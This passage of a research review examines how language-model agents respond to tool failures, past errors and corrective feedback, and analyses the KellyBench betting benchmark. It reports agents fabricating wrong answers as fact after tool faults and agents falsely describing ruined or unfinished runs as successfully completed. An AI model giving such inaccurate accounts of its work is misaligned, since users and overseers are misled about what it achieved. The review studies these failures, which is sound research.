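Later experiments vary the kind of failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced one fault into each of 24 multi-step tasks and tested a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter), and in 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had succeeded, so even the 58.8 percent figure overstates how often they caught the fault.

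As in Ye's experiment, the results look different when compared with the control. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task. But two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time, so a recovery rate of about 60 percent after a timeout is close to normal. Only a missing tool clearly did harm, with recovery at 39.9 percent. Recovery after wrong values was 60.4 percent, but this measure can miss the harm they do, because an agent that reads a false number to the user leaves no trace of it in the environment.

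Reasoning did not help overall. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than their ordinary counterparts, but noticed problems 9.3 points less often and recovered equally often. Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this had no measurable effect on how often they noticed problems. Ye's policy, by contrast, told the agent what to do after a failure, and Ye's tools reported every failure. The two results are compatible if agents follow a rule about what to do next more easily than a general instruction to be watchful, though no experiment has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same models.

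Agents in Kraishan's trials called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 percent of runs with a fault. They nearly always changed the arguments, and identical repeats occurred in less than 2 percent of runs. A loop like Kimi K2.5's 50 identical commands therefore seems unusual, at least in trials that end after 15 calls.

The type of fault also affects what an agent does when it cannot recover. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with faults in a working file system, databases and a web server. The agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of runs and stated a wrong final answer as fact in 6 to 26 percent. They fabricated most often when tools returned partial data, in up to 38 percent of runs. They were more likely to admit failure after a flat refusal, such as a denied permission. *When Tools Fail*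 (2026), which introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, also reports that agents often don't notice when a response has the right format but false content. ToolMaze tasks have alternative routes, as in *Hell or High Water*, and some of the failures are temporary.

When a failure is temporary, the agent should try the same tool again, which is the opposite of the response that Ye tested. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that models often fail to do this too. They tested six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters with an error that a retry would fix, and five of them repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. Llama models tended to stop working on the task when the researchers replaced the failed call in the history with a note about it, but not when they kept the failed call and added the same note as a new user message.

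## Experiments on past choices, past errors and corrections

In Ye's meeting experiment, DeepSeek kept going back to a group of tools that had stopped working. This kind of persistence has at least three possible causes. An agent may stick with an approach because it chose that approach, as people often do. It may imitate its own failed attempts when they fill its context, as language models tend to do. Or it may receive a clear correction and fail to use it.

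These explanations make different predictions. If commitment is the cause, an agent should drop a failing plan more readily when someone else chose it. If the context is the cause, a cleaner context should help no matter who chose the plan. If the agent resists correction, errors should persist even after accurate and detailed feedback.

### Staw's investment task

Escalation of commitment means continuing with a failing course because of what one has already put into it. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with a business exercise in which participants played a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All then learned how the funded division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. People put the most money into the original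 division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Under the sunk-cost rule, neither the first $10 million nor who spent it should affect the second decision.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran this exercise and three variations on OpenAI's o4-mini, for 6,500 trials in all. The basic version had 500 trials in each of four conditions.

| Who made the first choice | How the division did | Average amount it then received, out of $20M |
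|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | $4.65M |
| A predecessor | Badly | $5.18M |
| The model | Well | $14.41M |
| A predecessor | Well | $14.19M |

The model cut funding to failing divisions, and cut slightly more when it had chosen the division itself, which is the opposite of what people do. It never gave a failing division it had chosen more than $8 million. The small difference between its own choices and inherited ones may have nothing to do with who made the choice, because only the prompt for its own choices included a warning that its job depended on sound judgment.

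In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 26 percent of 2,000 trials, but this figure counts agreement with either plan. In 492 of those 520 trials, the model agreed with a plan to move the money, which is the opposite of escalation. In the other 28, it agreed with a plan to reinvest in a division that had done well.

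The model never endorsed reinvesting in a failing division, but it also rejected 87 percent of the proposals to leave one, which makes the first result weaker evidence of good judgment. When a division had done well, the model backed abandoning it in 86 percent of trials, although in the first study it had given successful divisions most of the money. Either its advice was erratic or the coding contains a mistake, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

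### Pairs of models, and a role with personal stakes

The third study had 500 trials in which two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before allocating the money. The original division had always done badly. When the prompts described the agents as peers, 249 of 251 pairs escalated (99.2 percent). When the prompts described one as a vice-president with the final say and the other as an assistant, 115 of 249 pairs escalated (46.2 percent).

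When working alone, o4-mini had always given its failing choice less than half the money, so these are very large changes. However, the paper does not define how large an allocation counts as escalation, and some of its figures conflict. It reports that the consumer division's average share was 0.462 in hierarchies and 0.992 among peers, the same digits as the escalation rates. Two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would average 0.73 overall, but the paper reports 0.487. The escalation counts reproduce the paper's chi-square statistic, so the error is probably in the average shares. The result should be replicated with several models before anyone concludes that discussion between agents makes them escalate.

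In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. The division was declining while its rival gained momentum. The executive had stock options tied to the failing division, an insecure job, a divorce under way and a child's university fees to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget, and at least 60 percent in 97.45 percent of trials.

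This prompt nearly dictates the answer by having the model decide as a leader under pressure from sunk costs, reputation and professional identity. A model that plays the part well should escalate. Funding the division might even be in the executive's interest because of the stock options. The study has no control with the same history but without the personal pressures, so it cannot show which part of the prompt mattered.

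The 2,000 trials also provide less information than one would expect from so many. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60 percent, so at least about half of the trials must have produced one of these two exact figures. The study shows that a prompt can make o4-mini escalate, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent would do so with an ordinary job description.

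### Sunk costs in later experiments

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, also found no sunk-cost effect in single decisions. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to decide whether to continue a project, and mentioned past investment in only some of the prompts. The experiment had twelve versions, which varied the scenario, the model's assigned personality and whether the prompt named the psychological effect. Mentioning past investment made no difference in nine versions and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people. But the prompts stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the bias unlikely to appear.

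Bose's conformity experiment helps explain the result for the executive with the divorce. The same model never followed a group's obviously wrong answer when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it did so in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment. Some models will evidently reproduce a well-known human bias if the prompt suggests that it is expected.

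*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) describes experiments closer to an agent's situation. The agents searched small collections of documents about invented people and events. In one task, they had to find which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. Four documents lead to the answer, and a separate trail through the organising committee is a dead end.

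Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten searches along the dead-end trail into the history at the start of runs, as though the agent had made them. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. The control history had the same structure and almost the same length, but its searches concerned unrelated documents. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as switching if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

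Eight of the nine models switched less often after ten dead-end searches than after the control history. The drop was 15.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next's rate fell the most, from 87 to 23.5 percent, while the other models still switched in more than 80 percent of runs. Context length cannot explain these differences, because the control history was just as long.

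Ownership does not seem to explain them either. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu gave agents a summary of the same dead-end work, described either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's notes. They detected no difference in switching in any of ten models. The largest gap was in Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less after another assistant's work, the opposite of what commitment to its own work would produce.

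The dead-end effect may be partly due to the instructions, which told the agent to continue its investigation from where it left off. An agent could reasonably take this to mean staying on the same trail. The agents also had not done the earlier work themselves. In an exploratory version, rigged search results led agents into the dead end through their own searches. Many of those runs ended before the agent reached an ordinary search, but most agents that did reach one switched trails.

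### Errors in the context

If the content of the record matters more than its author, a record full of mistakes could cause further mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total.

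Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would give a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 turns without one. Accuracy fell as the run went on, so the compounding formula from the first section, which assumes constant accuracy, would overestimate the chance of an error-free run here.

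In this test, Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake does not automatically make later turns wrong. The decline must therefore have another cause, such as the growing length of the context or the errors in it.

To separate the effect of past errors from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. The models' accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to produce probable continuations of a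 text, and another wrong total is more probable after a list of wrong totals.

Making models larger reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Reasoning before each answer, often called thinking, removed the effect of errors. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the history were wrong as when they were all correct.

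Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may have weakened its tendency to continue whatever text it receives. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, because the context no longer held their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. In that case, thinking may protect an agent less when it must rely on earlier results it cannot recalculate. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation, reporting that multi-turn reinforcement learning does not consistently improve individual steps but helps more after errors and late in long runs.

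Thinking also greatly extended how much models could do in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, with at least 80 percent accuracy. These 2025 figures measure endurance within a single turn, so they are not evidence about how a model handles its own past errors.

Other remedies for self-conditioning were less successful. Asking models to recheck their totals helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Removing old turns from the context worked better, though it suits this task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

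It is less clear how often self-conditioning affects real agents. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated records of failed runs and judged that self-conditioning resembled what happened in roughly 20 percent of failures in GAIA (general research questions), 33 percent in WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But the categories they searched for include inefficient plans and misjudged progress, which can have many other causes, so showing that earlier errors were responsible would require rerunning the tasks with those errors removed.

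### Failed calls with error messages

In the adding task, no one tells the model that its totals are wrong. An agent usually sees an error message next to its failed call, and the message ought to discourage a repeat. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether it does in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure, called corrective gain, is

G = log P(failed call | context before the attempt) − log P(failed call | context with the call and its error message).

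Seeing a call fail made all six models more likely to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had received the call. The models still became much more likely to repeat the failed call, and its presence in the context alone accounted for 83 percent of the total effect. In a second test, on repairing short programs, real error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but the tendency to copy it was far stronger.

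Companies do not use models this small for long unattended runs. Within each model family, the effect was milder in the larger version, but Gumaan warns against extending the trend to much larger models. Identical repeats were rare in Kraishan's trials with larger models, so copying on this scale is probably uncommon among them. A weaker tendency to repeat the same kind of call would be harder to detect.

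If failed attempts contaminate the context, an agent should do better after clearing it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. If attempts were independent, three should solve 98.6 percent of the problems, but they solved only 81.2 percent. Yang's model fits this gap by making an error at each step 7.1 times as likely after a failed attempt. But the gap would also appear if some problems were too hard for the agent, since it would fail those every time, even with a clean context.

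Direct tests are less encouraging. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports that a fresh context changed how agents failed but did not make them succeed more often, though with only 20 attempts per condition. In Gumaan's tests, deleting the failed call made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because it restored the context that had produced the call. A record of failure can therefore encourage repetition and still contain information the agent needs.

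An error that the agent fixes may also have a different effect from one it leaves uncorrected. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at pairs of errors within the same run. Agents recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors when the earlier error was of the same type, and from 47.5 percent when it was of a different type. The paper suggests that agents reuse the earlier fix, but they may just be better at fixing the kinds of error that tend to recur.

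### Feedback Friction

Error messages often contain little information about how to fix the problem. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with much more helpful feedback. One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model explains the mistake without revealing the solution. This second model, GPT-4.1 mini in the main version, has the correct answer and, for some datasets, a full worked solution. The solver then tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds.

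The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Detailed feedback clearly helped. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3 percent with it, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Every solver ended below its target accuracy, the score it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percent below target on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

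Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, sort the errors that the two Claude versions never fixed. The largest category was feedback resistance, in which the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude did not use it. It accounted for 62.8 to 100 percent of the remaining errors, depending on the dataset and the version of Claude. Most of the others came from poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with o4-mini's labels 96 percent of the time.

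Some of these percentages come from very few questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 15 to 25 percent is about five to seven of them. The word "resistance" also covers two failures. A solver may reject the feedback, or it may accept that its third step is wrong but lack the skill to do that step. Lack of skill probably explains much of the result on a multiplication task with unfamiliar hexadecimal rules, where no model got above 20 percent.

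The multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of a failure to update, because ruling out a rejected answer requires no knowledge of the subject. MMLU, a general knowledge test, has four options per question, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt. But Jiang and colleagues found that models often stayed with the same one or two options through several rounds of feedback.

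The cause is still unknown. Neither a solver's initial confidence, the familiarity of the topic, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted whether it would improve. Different models got stuck on different questions. Making the solver's output more random had little effect. Generating 25 answers and discarding any it had already tried helped, but not enough to reach the target.

The benefit of discarding old answers suggests that copying contributes to the problem. The solver sees all its rejected answers each time it tries again. Jiang and colleagues do not report a version that keeps the feedback but removes those answers, so their experiment cannot separate resistance to correction from self-conditioning. More than copying may be involved, since Claude 3.7 fell short even with extended thinking, while thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, though the models and tasks were different.

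Models use most of the corrections they get. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without feedback. On its more natural examples, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o gave more weight to advice that contradicted their answers than an ideal reasoner would. But these models and o1-preview kept their first answer more often when they could see it than when the researchers hid it. This tendency resembles commitment to an earlier choice, but it depends on having the answer in the context.

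### Comparing the three explanations

Each explanation suggests a change that should make an agent less persistent or less likely to repeat its errors. The table shows what happened when researchers made these changes.

| Explanation | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to its own choice | Attribute the choice or the work to someone else | o4-mini gave a failing division slightly more money (Barkett and colleagues); no detectable difference in ten search agents (Xiao and Yu) |
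| Errors in the context | Replace wrong answers in the history with correct ones | Higher accuracy without thinking, no difference with it (Sinha and colleagues) |
| Resistance to correction | Give more detailed feedback | Higher accuracy, but still below target (Jiang and colleagues) |

The commitment explanation has the least support. The clearest cases of escalation come from a prompt that nearly asked for it and from a study of pairs that reports inconsistent figures. The evidence for the context explanation is stronger because the experiments change the history while keeping the task the same. Dead-end searches made Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to switch, so this evidence also covers recent models. However, this effect differs from copying arithmetic errors, and thinking may not prevent it. Resistance to correction is well documented as an outcome, but its cause may be a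 mixture of copying and missing skill.

DeepSeek's return to its old tools doesn't fit any of these perfectly. By the time the tools changed, its context held many successful calls to group B, so it may have been imitating past successes rather than past errors. It also switched once it had Ye's short policy, which is evidence that it wasn't deeply resistant to feedback.

### From a single decision to a long run

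o4-mini cut its losses in Staw's exercise, but it might still persist with a failing plan over a long run. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), which has agents manage a simulated company's finances month by month, describes two such failures in other models. GPT-5.4 explored the company's situation at the start and never revisited its analysis. It relied on increasingly outdated information for 27 months, then stopped engaging until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made repeated forecasts but almost never closed its books, the step that settles the accounts for a period. It delayed raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

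Staw's exercise presents five years of results and an alternative, then requires a new decision. An agent in a long run has to look up the results, notice that they are poor and decide to reconsider. GPT-5.4 never reached the point of reconsidering, so handling sunk costs well would not have helped it.

Acting on the decision is also much easier in the exercise than in an agent's task, because the model only has to write down two amounts. An agent that decides to abandon a strategy may need dozens of tool calls to replace it, and it can return to the old one at any of them. Qwen3.5 showed an example of the knowledge-action gap when it made forecasts but did not act on them.

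The exercise also provides a short, clear record, while a long run may produce noisy results among hundreds of the agent's own actions, some of them mistaken. Compaction may have removed the early warnings. Staw's exercise is famous enough that a model may have learned the right answer from its training data, but knowing that answer is unlikely to help it recognise the same problem in a failing company.

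Researchers could test these explanations by interrupting a run while the agent is persisting with a failing plan, then giving the same model a short, neutral summary of the results in a fresh context and asking whether to continue. If the model recommended stopping, the agent in the original run probably failed to notice the problem, was hindered by its cluttered context, or decided to stop but did not act on that decision. If the model recommended continuing, the fault would be in how it judged the evidence. None of the experiments above included this comparison.

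## A simulated betting season: KellyBench

Unlike the participants in Staw's exercise, agents in KellyBench have to decide for themselves when to reconsider. The benchmark, from the London company General Reasoning, covers a full season of football betting. Grady and colleagues ran five models through the season five times each. All five models lost money on average, and some agents kept betting with forecasting models whose faults they had already described in writing.

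### The task

The simulation replays the 2023/24 season of the English Premier League, divided into 120 matchdays. An agent starts with £220. On each matchday it sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, then bets on a match's result (home win, draw or away win) or on whether the match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It must place at least one bet, though a penny is enough. It then calls a tool that settles the bets, reports the new balance and supplies the latest results and player statistics.

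The agent can write and run Python programs to make its forecasts. It has match records going back to 1993, odds going back to 2002, and player statistics going back to 2008, but no internet access. Its instructions are to grow its money as much as possible over the season by following a rule-based strategy rather than intuition.

A run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, so the agent's context has to be compacted. The environment also changes over time. Teams improve and decline, three new teams enter the league each year, and this season had 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67. A forecasting model that fitted past data well could get worse as the season went on, but the agent could use the new data after each matchday to notice and correct this.

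After each matchday, the agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its money, log(W_(t+1)/W_t), where W_t is the balance before the bets and W_(t+1) is the balance after them. Over the season, these rewards add up to log(final balance / starting balance). Doubling the money and then halving it therefore gives a total of zero, and losing everything gives a reward of negative infinity.

### The Kelly criterion

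This reward is closely tied to a formula that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. It gives the share of their money that a bettor should stake for the fastest long-run growth:

f* = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the probability that the bet wins, and r is the profit on each pound staked if it does. For an even-money bet, r is 1, so a bettor with a 52.5 percent chance of winning should stake 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05, or 5 percent of their money. At 50 percent the formula gives zero, and below that a negative number, so the bettor should not bet.

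The mathematician Edward Thorp first used the formula in practice for card counting at blackjack, as he recounts in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (1997). A card counter can calculate p, but a football bettor has to estimate it, and errors are expensive. Suppose the bettor above stakes 5 percent on each of 200 bets. If the true chance of winning is 52.5 percent, £220 typically grows to about £283. If it is 47.5 percent, the £220 typically shrinks to about £104. Many bettors therefore stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. With a quarter of the Kelly stake, the £220 typically becomes about £245 in the first case and £191 in the second.

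Kelly's work also shows when betting can pay at all. If the odds include no bookmaker's margin and the bettor spreads their money across the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, the growth rate is

g = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p),

where p* is the true set of probabilities, q is the set implied by the odds, p is the bettor's own, and D measures how far one set is from another. The bettor's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. A good forecaster will still lose to a better one.

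### Results

The last column of the table uses log loss to compare the accuracy of each model's forecasts with that of the odds, on the bets the model placed. A positive number means the odds were more accurate.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Average bets | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 | +0.016 |
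| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 | +0.080 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. The log loss figures show that poor forecasts, not just reckless stakes, were a large part of the problem. These figures may somewhat overstate the models' forecasting error across all matches, because an agent bets on the matches where it disagrees most with the market, which are often those where its own error is largest.

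Luck had a large effect on individual runs. The best GPT-5.4 run ended with about £295. In that run, the model staked £8.64 at odds of 10 on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa and got back £86.40. If that bet had lost and everything else had stayed the same, the run would have finished with about £209, a loss. Grady and colleagues also built 50,000 artificial seasons by drawing matchday returns at random from the Opus 4.6 runs, and about a third of those seasons ended in profit.

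Press reports give different figures because they describe an earlier version. Jacobs's *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* describes eight models with three attempts each. For that version, Kyunghyang Shinmun's Korean news report *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실”* gives average losses of 13.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 43.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The current version has five runs per model, which was enough to move GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus 4.6 and raise Gemini's average loss by 23 percentage points. Statistical tests on the matchday returns distinguish Opus 4.6 from the three weaker models but not from GPT-5.4. These tests may overstate the differences because every run used the same matches.

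All of these models were available by April 2026, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

### What went wrong, by function

Grady and colleagues counted how many of the 25 runs showed each failure. The first column of the table below groups these counts by the terms introduced earlier, such as updating and stopping. A run can be counted in more than one row.

| Type of failure | What happened | Runs affected |
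|---|---|---|
| Updating | No general method for newly promoted teams | 22 |
| Updating | Never refitted the forecasting model | 7 (but see below) |
| Stopping | Declared the task complete during the season | 8 |
| Knowledge-action gap | Wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it to bet | 7 |
| Skill | Consistently wrong probabilities for draws or outsiders | 22 |
| Skill | Failed to call the betting tools correctly | 13 |
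| Skill | No Kelly stakes or other principled stakes when betting | 9 |
| Skill | Answers leaked into the data used for testing or prediction | 7 |

The counts include no category for detection, so the evidence on that comes from descriptions of individual runs.

### Updating: old models and new teams

After each matchday, an agent could use the new data to refit its forecasting model, a statistical program it had written. If it didn't, the odds would keep changing to reflect new results while its forecasts stayed the same.

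According to the paper's text, most runs fitted their models once and never updated them, but its table of failures lists only 7 of 25. The descriptions of individual runs support the text. Four Gemini runs never used new data, and the summary lists Kimi K2.5's adaptation as "None", which would add five more. In those descriptions, about seven runs did refit their models (three by GPT-5.4, two by Opus 4.6, and one each by GLM-5 and Gemini), so the table may have counted these runs by mistake.

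Newly promoted teams caused trouble even on the first matchday. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the data contained no Premier League matches for them. Burnley's most recent top-division season was two years old, and Sheffield United's was three years old.

Opus 4.6's first bet in one run shows how a bad forecast can make the Kelly formula recommend too large a stake. Burnley were at home to Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds on a Burnley win were 8, which implied a 12.5 percent chance, but the agent's model gave 40.1 percent. With p = 0.401 and r = 7, the formula recommends staking 31.5 percent of the money, whereas at the market's 12.5 percent it recommends staking nothing. The agent's program used a quarter of the recommended stake, so it bet £17. It lost £28 in total on this bet and two smaller ones on the same match.

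Several agents recognised that their forecasts for the promoted teams made no sense. One GLM-5 agent noticed on the first matchday that it had no data on Luton and that its apparent advantage was an artefact. It wrote a rule to skip Luton's matches, then lost money on Burnley and Sheffield United for the rest of the season. In several runs, Opus 4.6 correctly identified errors in its forecasts for these teams but bet on those forecasts anyway, because it was supposed to follow its model. One GPT-5.4 program avoided the problem by ignoring team names it did not recognise and using the bookmakers' odds for those teams. This could not give it an advantage over the market, but it kept the program from calculating large advantages that did not exist.

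### Detection, and diagnoses that changed nothing

The clearest example of the knowledge-action gap is a GLM-5 run in which the agent wrote three critiques of its own strategy but never corrected its model. It correctly wrote that it assumed too many draws, overestimated home advantage and misjudged promoted teams. In one critique, it compared a 40 percent forecast for home wins with an actual rate of about 30 percent, the example used earlier to illustrate Wald's test.

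The agent did respond to some of the evidence, though. After its balance fell to £93, it became more selective about its bets and recovered to about £189, the best result of any GLM-5 run. Its mistake about the draw rate is also less obvious than it sounds. The agent had fixed the rate at 25 percent, a reasonable assumption given the historical average of about 97 draws in 380 matches, but it didn't change the rate when this season produced only 82 draws, or 22 percent.

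GLM-5 saved its critiques as files, so compaction probably did not erase these diagnoses altogether. To act on them, GLM-5 would still have had to reopen the files and change its program based on what they concluded.

Other agents had evidence that their strategies were losing but did not treat it as such. One Gemini agent relaxed its betting rule until it accepted bets on which its own model predicted losses of up to 10 percent, and it went bankrupt. Another Gemini agent that went bankrupt wrote that it had "successfully met the system's objective". A GLM-5 agent described a loss of 55 percent as a "successful completion", although it had written on the first day that its model was barely better than a simple baseline.

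Poor execution could also ruin a run whose plan was sound. The Kimi K2.5 run described at the start, with about 50 identical broken commands, ended in bankruptcy even though the agent had written a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount. The agent never ran the program that would have used that function. One of its malformed tool calls placed £251, or 98 percent of its money, on the match between Burnley and Luton. It must have had about £256 at that point, more than it started with.

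A budget check in the harness could have blocked the £251 bet regardless of what the agent had written. The only limit KellyBench places on a stake is the money available.

### Stopping

One Kimi K2.5 agent stopped both too early and too late in the same run. It wrote six "final season summary" documents, each claiming that the season was over, and its balance fell from about £149 at the first to £35 at the last. Partway through, according to the paper, the agent placed no bets for about 18 matchdays. This seems to conflict with the rule that every matchday requires a bet, so the exact sequence of events is uncertain.

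Another Kimi agent declared the season complete 39 times but kept betting, while its balance fell from £220 to £40. One of its forecasts gave Sheffield United, the bottom team, an enormous advantage because it used the club's win rate over thirty years.

After going bankrupt, a Gemini agent had nothing left to do but did not stop. It repeatedly checked the fixtures and its empty balance, producing 3,500 lines of output. A simple loop breaker should catch this easily, because the balance was zero and the same two calls kept repeating.

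The best way to stop betting would have been to stake a penny each matchday. Doing this all season would have cost at most £1.20, about half a percent of the starting money. Every model lost more than that on average. An agent that found no advantage over the market and switched to penny bets on the first day would have scored better than 21 or 22 of the 25 runs, depending on whether it beat one run that nearly broke even.

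### Runs that changed course

A few agents did respond well to poor results. The Opus 4.6 agent that lost £28 on the first matchday worked out that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win in general. It built a new model that estimated goals for each team and adjusted its predictions towards the bookmakers' odds. Its balance fell as low as £135 and then recovered to £219, almost exactly what it started with.

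The £28 loss was too little evidence to reject the model, but its estimate that a promoted team had a 40 percent chance against the champions was a good reason to look for a fault in it.

Another Opus 4.6 agent cut its stakes from 25 to 15 percent of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. Smaller stakes would slow the losses if the strategy was bad and keep some of the gains if it was good. The GPT-5.4 agent that switched to penny bets went further. It had used about 160 tool calls to build its model before placing a bet, but after comparing its forecasts with the odds, it still concluded that the model could not beat the market.

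Frequent changes do not guarantee a better result. A different GPT-5.4 agent tracked the returns of four betting rules and switched to whichever had done best so far. It lost 32.9 percent, the worst GPT-5.4 result. After a few dozen bets, the rule with the best returns may just be the luckiest, so an agent that switches this way can mistake noise for feedback.

### Whether adaptation improved returns

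Grady and colleagues sorted the runs by how much the agent adapted during the season. On average, fully adaptive runs lost 11.1 percent, partly adaptive runs 49.6 percent, and static runs 70.0 percent.

The stronger models also adapted more, so these differences do not show that adaptation caused the better returns. The ten runs by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost 9.6 percent on average, while the fifteen runs by the other models lost 69.1 percent. Model strength alone could explain nearly all of the gap between adaptive and static runs. Going broke early also distorts the comparison, because it leaves an agent less time to adapt. On the second matchday, one Gemini agent staked 38 percent of its balance across thirteen bets and never recovered.

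Comparing runs by the same model removes some of this confounding, but the results are mixed. The one Gemini agent that refitted its model daily gained 33.7 percent, while the other four lost an average of 91 percent. However, the agent that refitted daily also used small, disciplined stakes, which could explain much of the difference. The most profitable Opus 4.6 run never changed its procedure during the season. The GLM-5 run with daily refitting reached £464 after a few outsiders won, but it kept betting on outsiders, lost more than it had gained, and finished with £155.

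KellyBench's results are evidence that agents often fail to adapt, but much weaker evidence of how much money this costs. A better test of the cost would have the harness refit the forecasting model after every matchday in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and set stakes by the same fixed rule in every run.

### Whether a profit was possible

One objection is that no one could have made money with the data provided, because the Premier League betting market is very efficient. The odds came from shortly before kickoff, when bettors might have known about injuries and line-ups that the agent did not. Grady and colleagues reply that an agent can combine its own forecasts with the odds, which already reflect much of this information. They also tested a few baselines.

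| Strategy | Return | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Person with two years' experience of football models | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher with no betting experience | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4, average of five runs | −7.9% | 115 |
| Dixon-Coles, a statistical model published in 1997 | −15.4% | 249 |

Each person had a week to build a forecasting model. The experienced modeller tried about 260 features and kept fewer than 10, rejecting several that had worked for a few seasons but failed in the final test. By contrast, one GLM-5 agent found a strategy with a 2.6 percent return on past data and used it without checking it on seasons it had held back.

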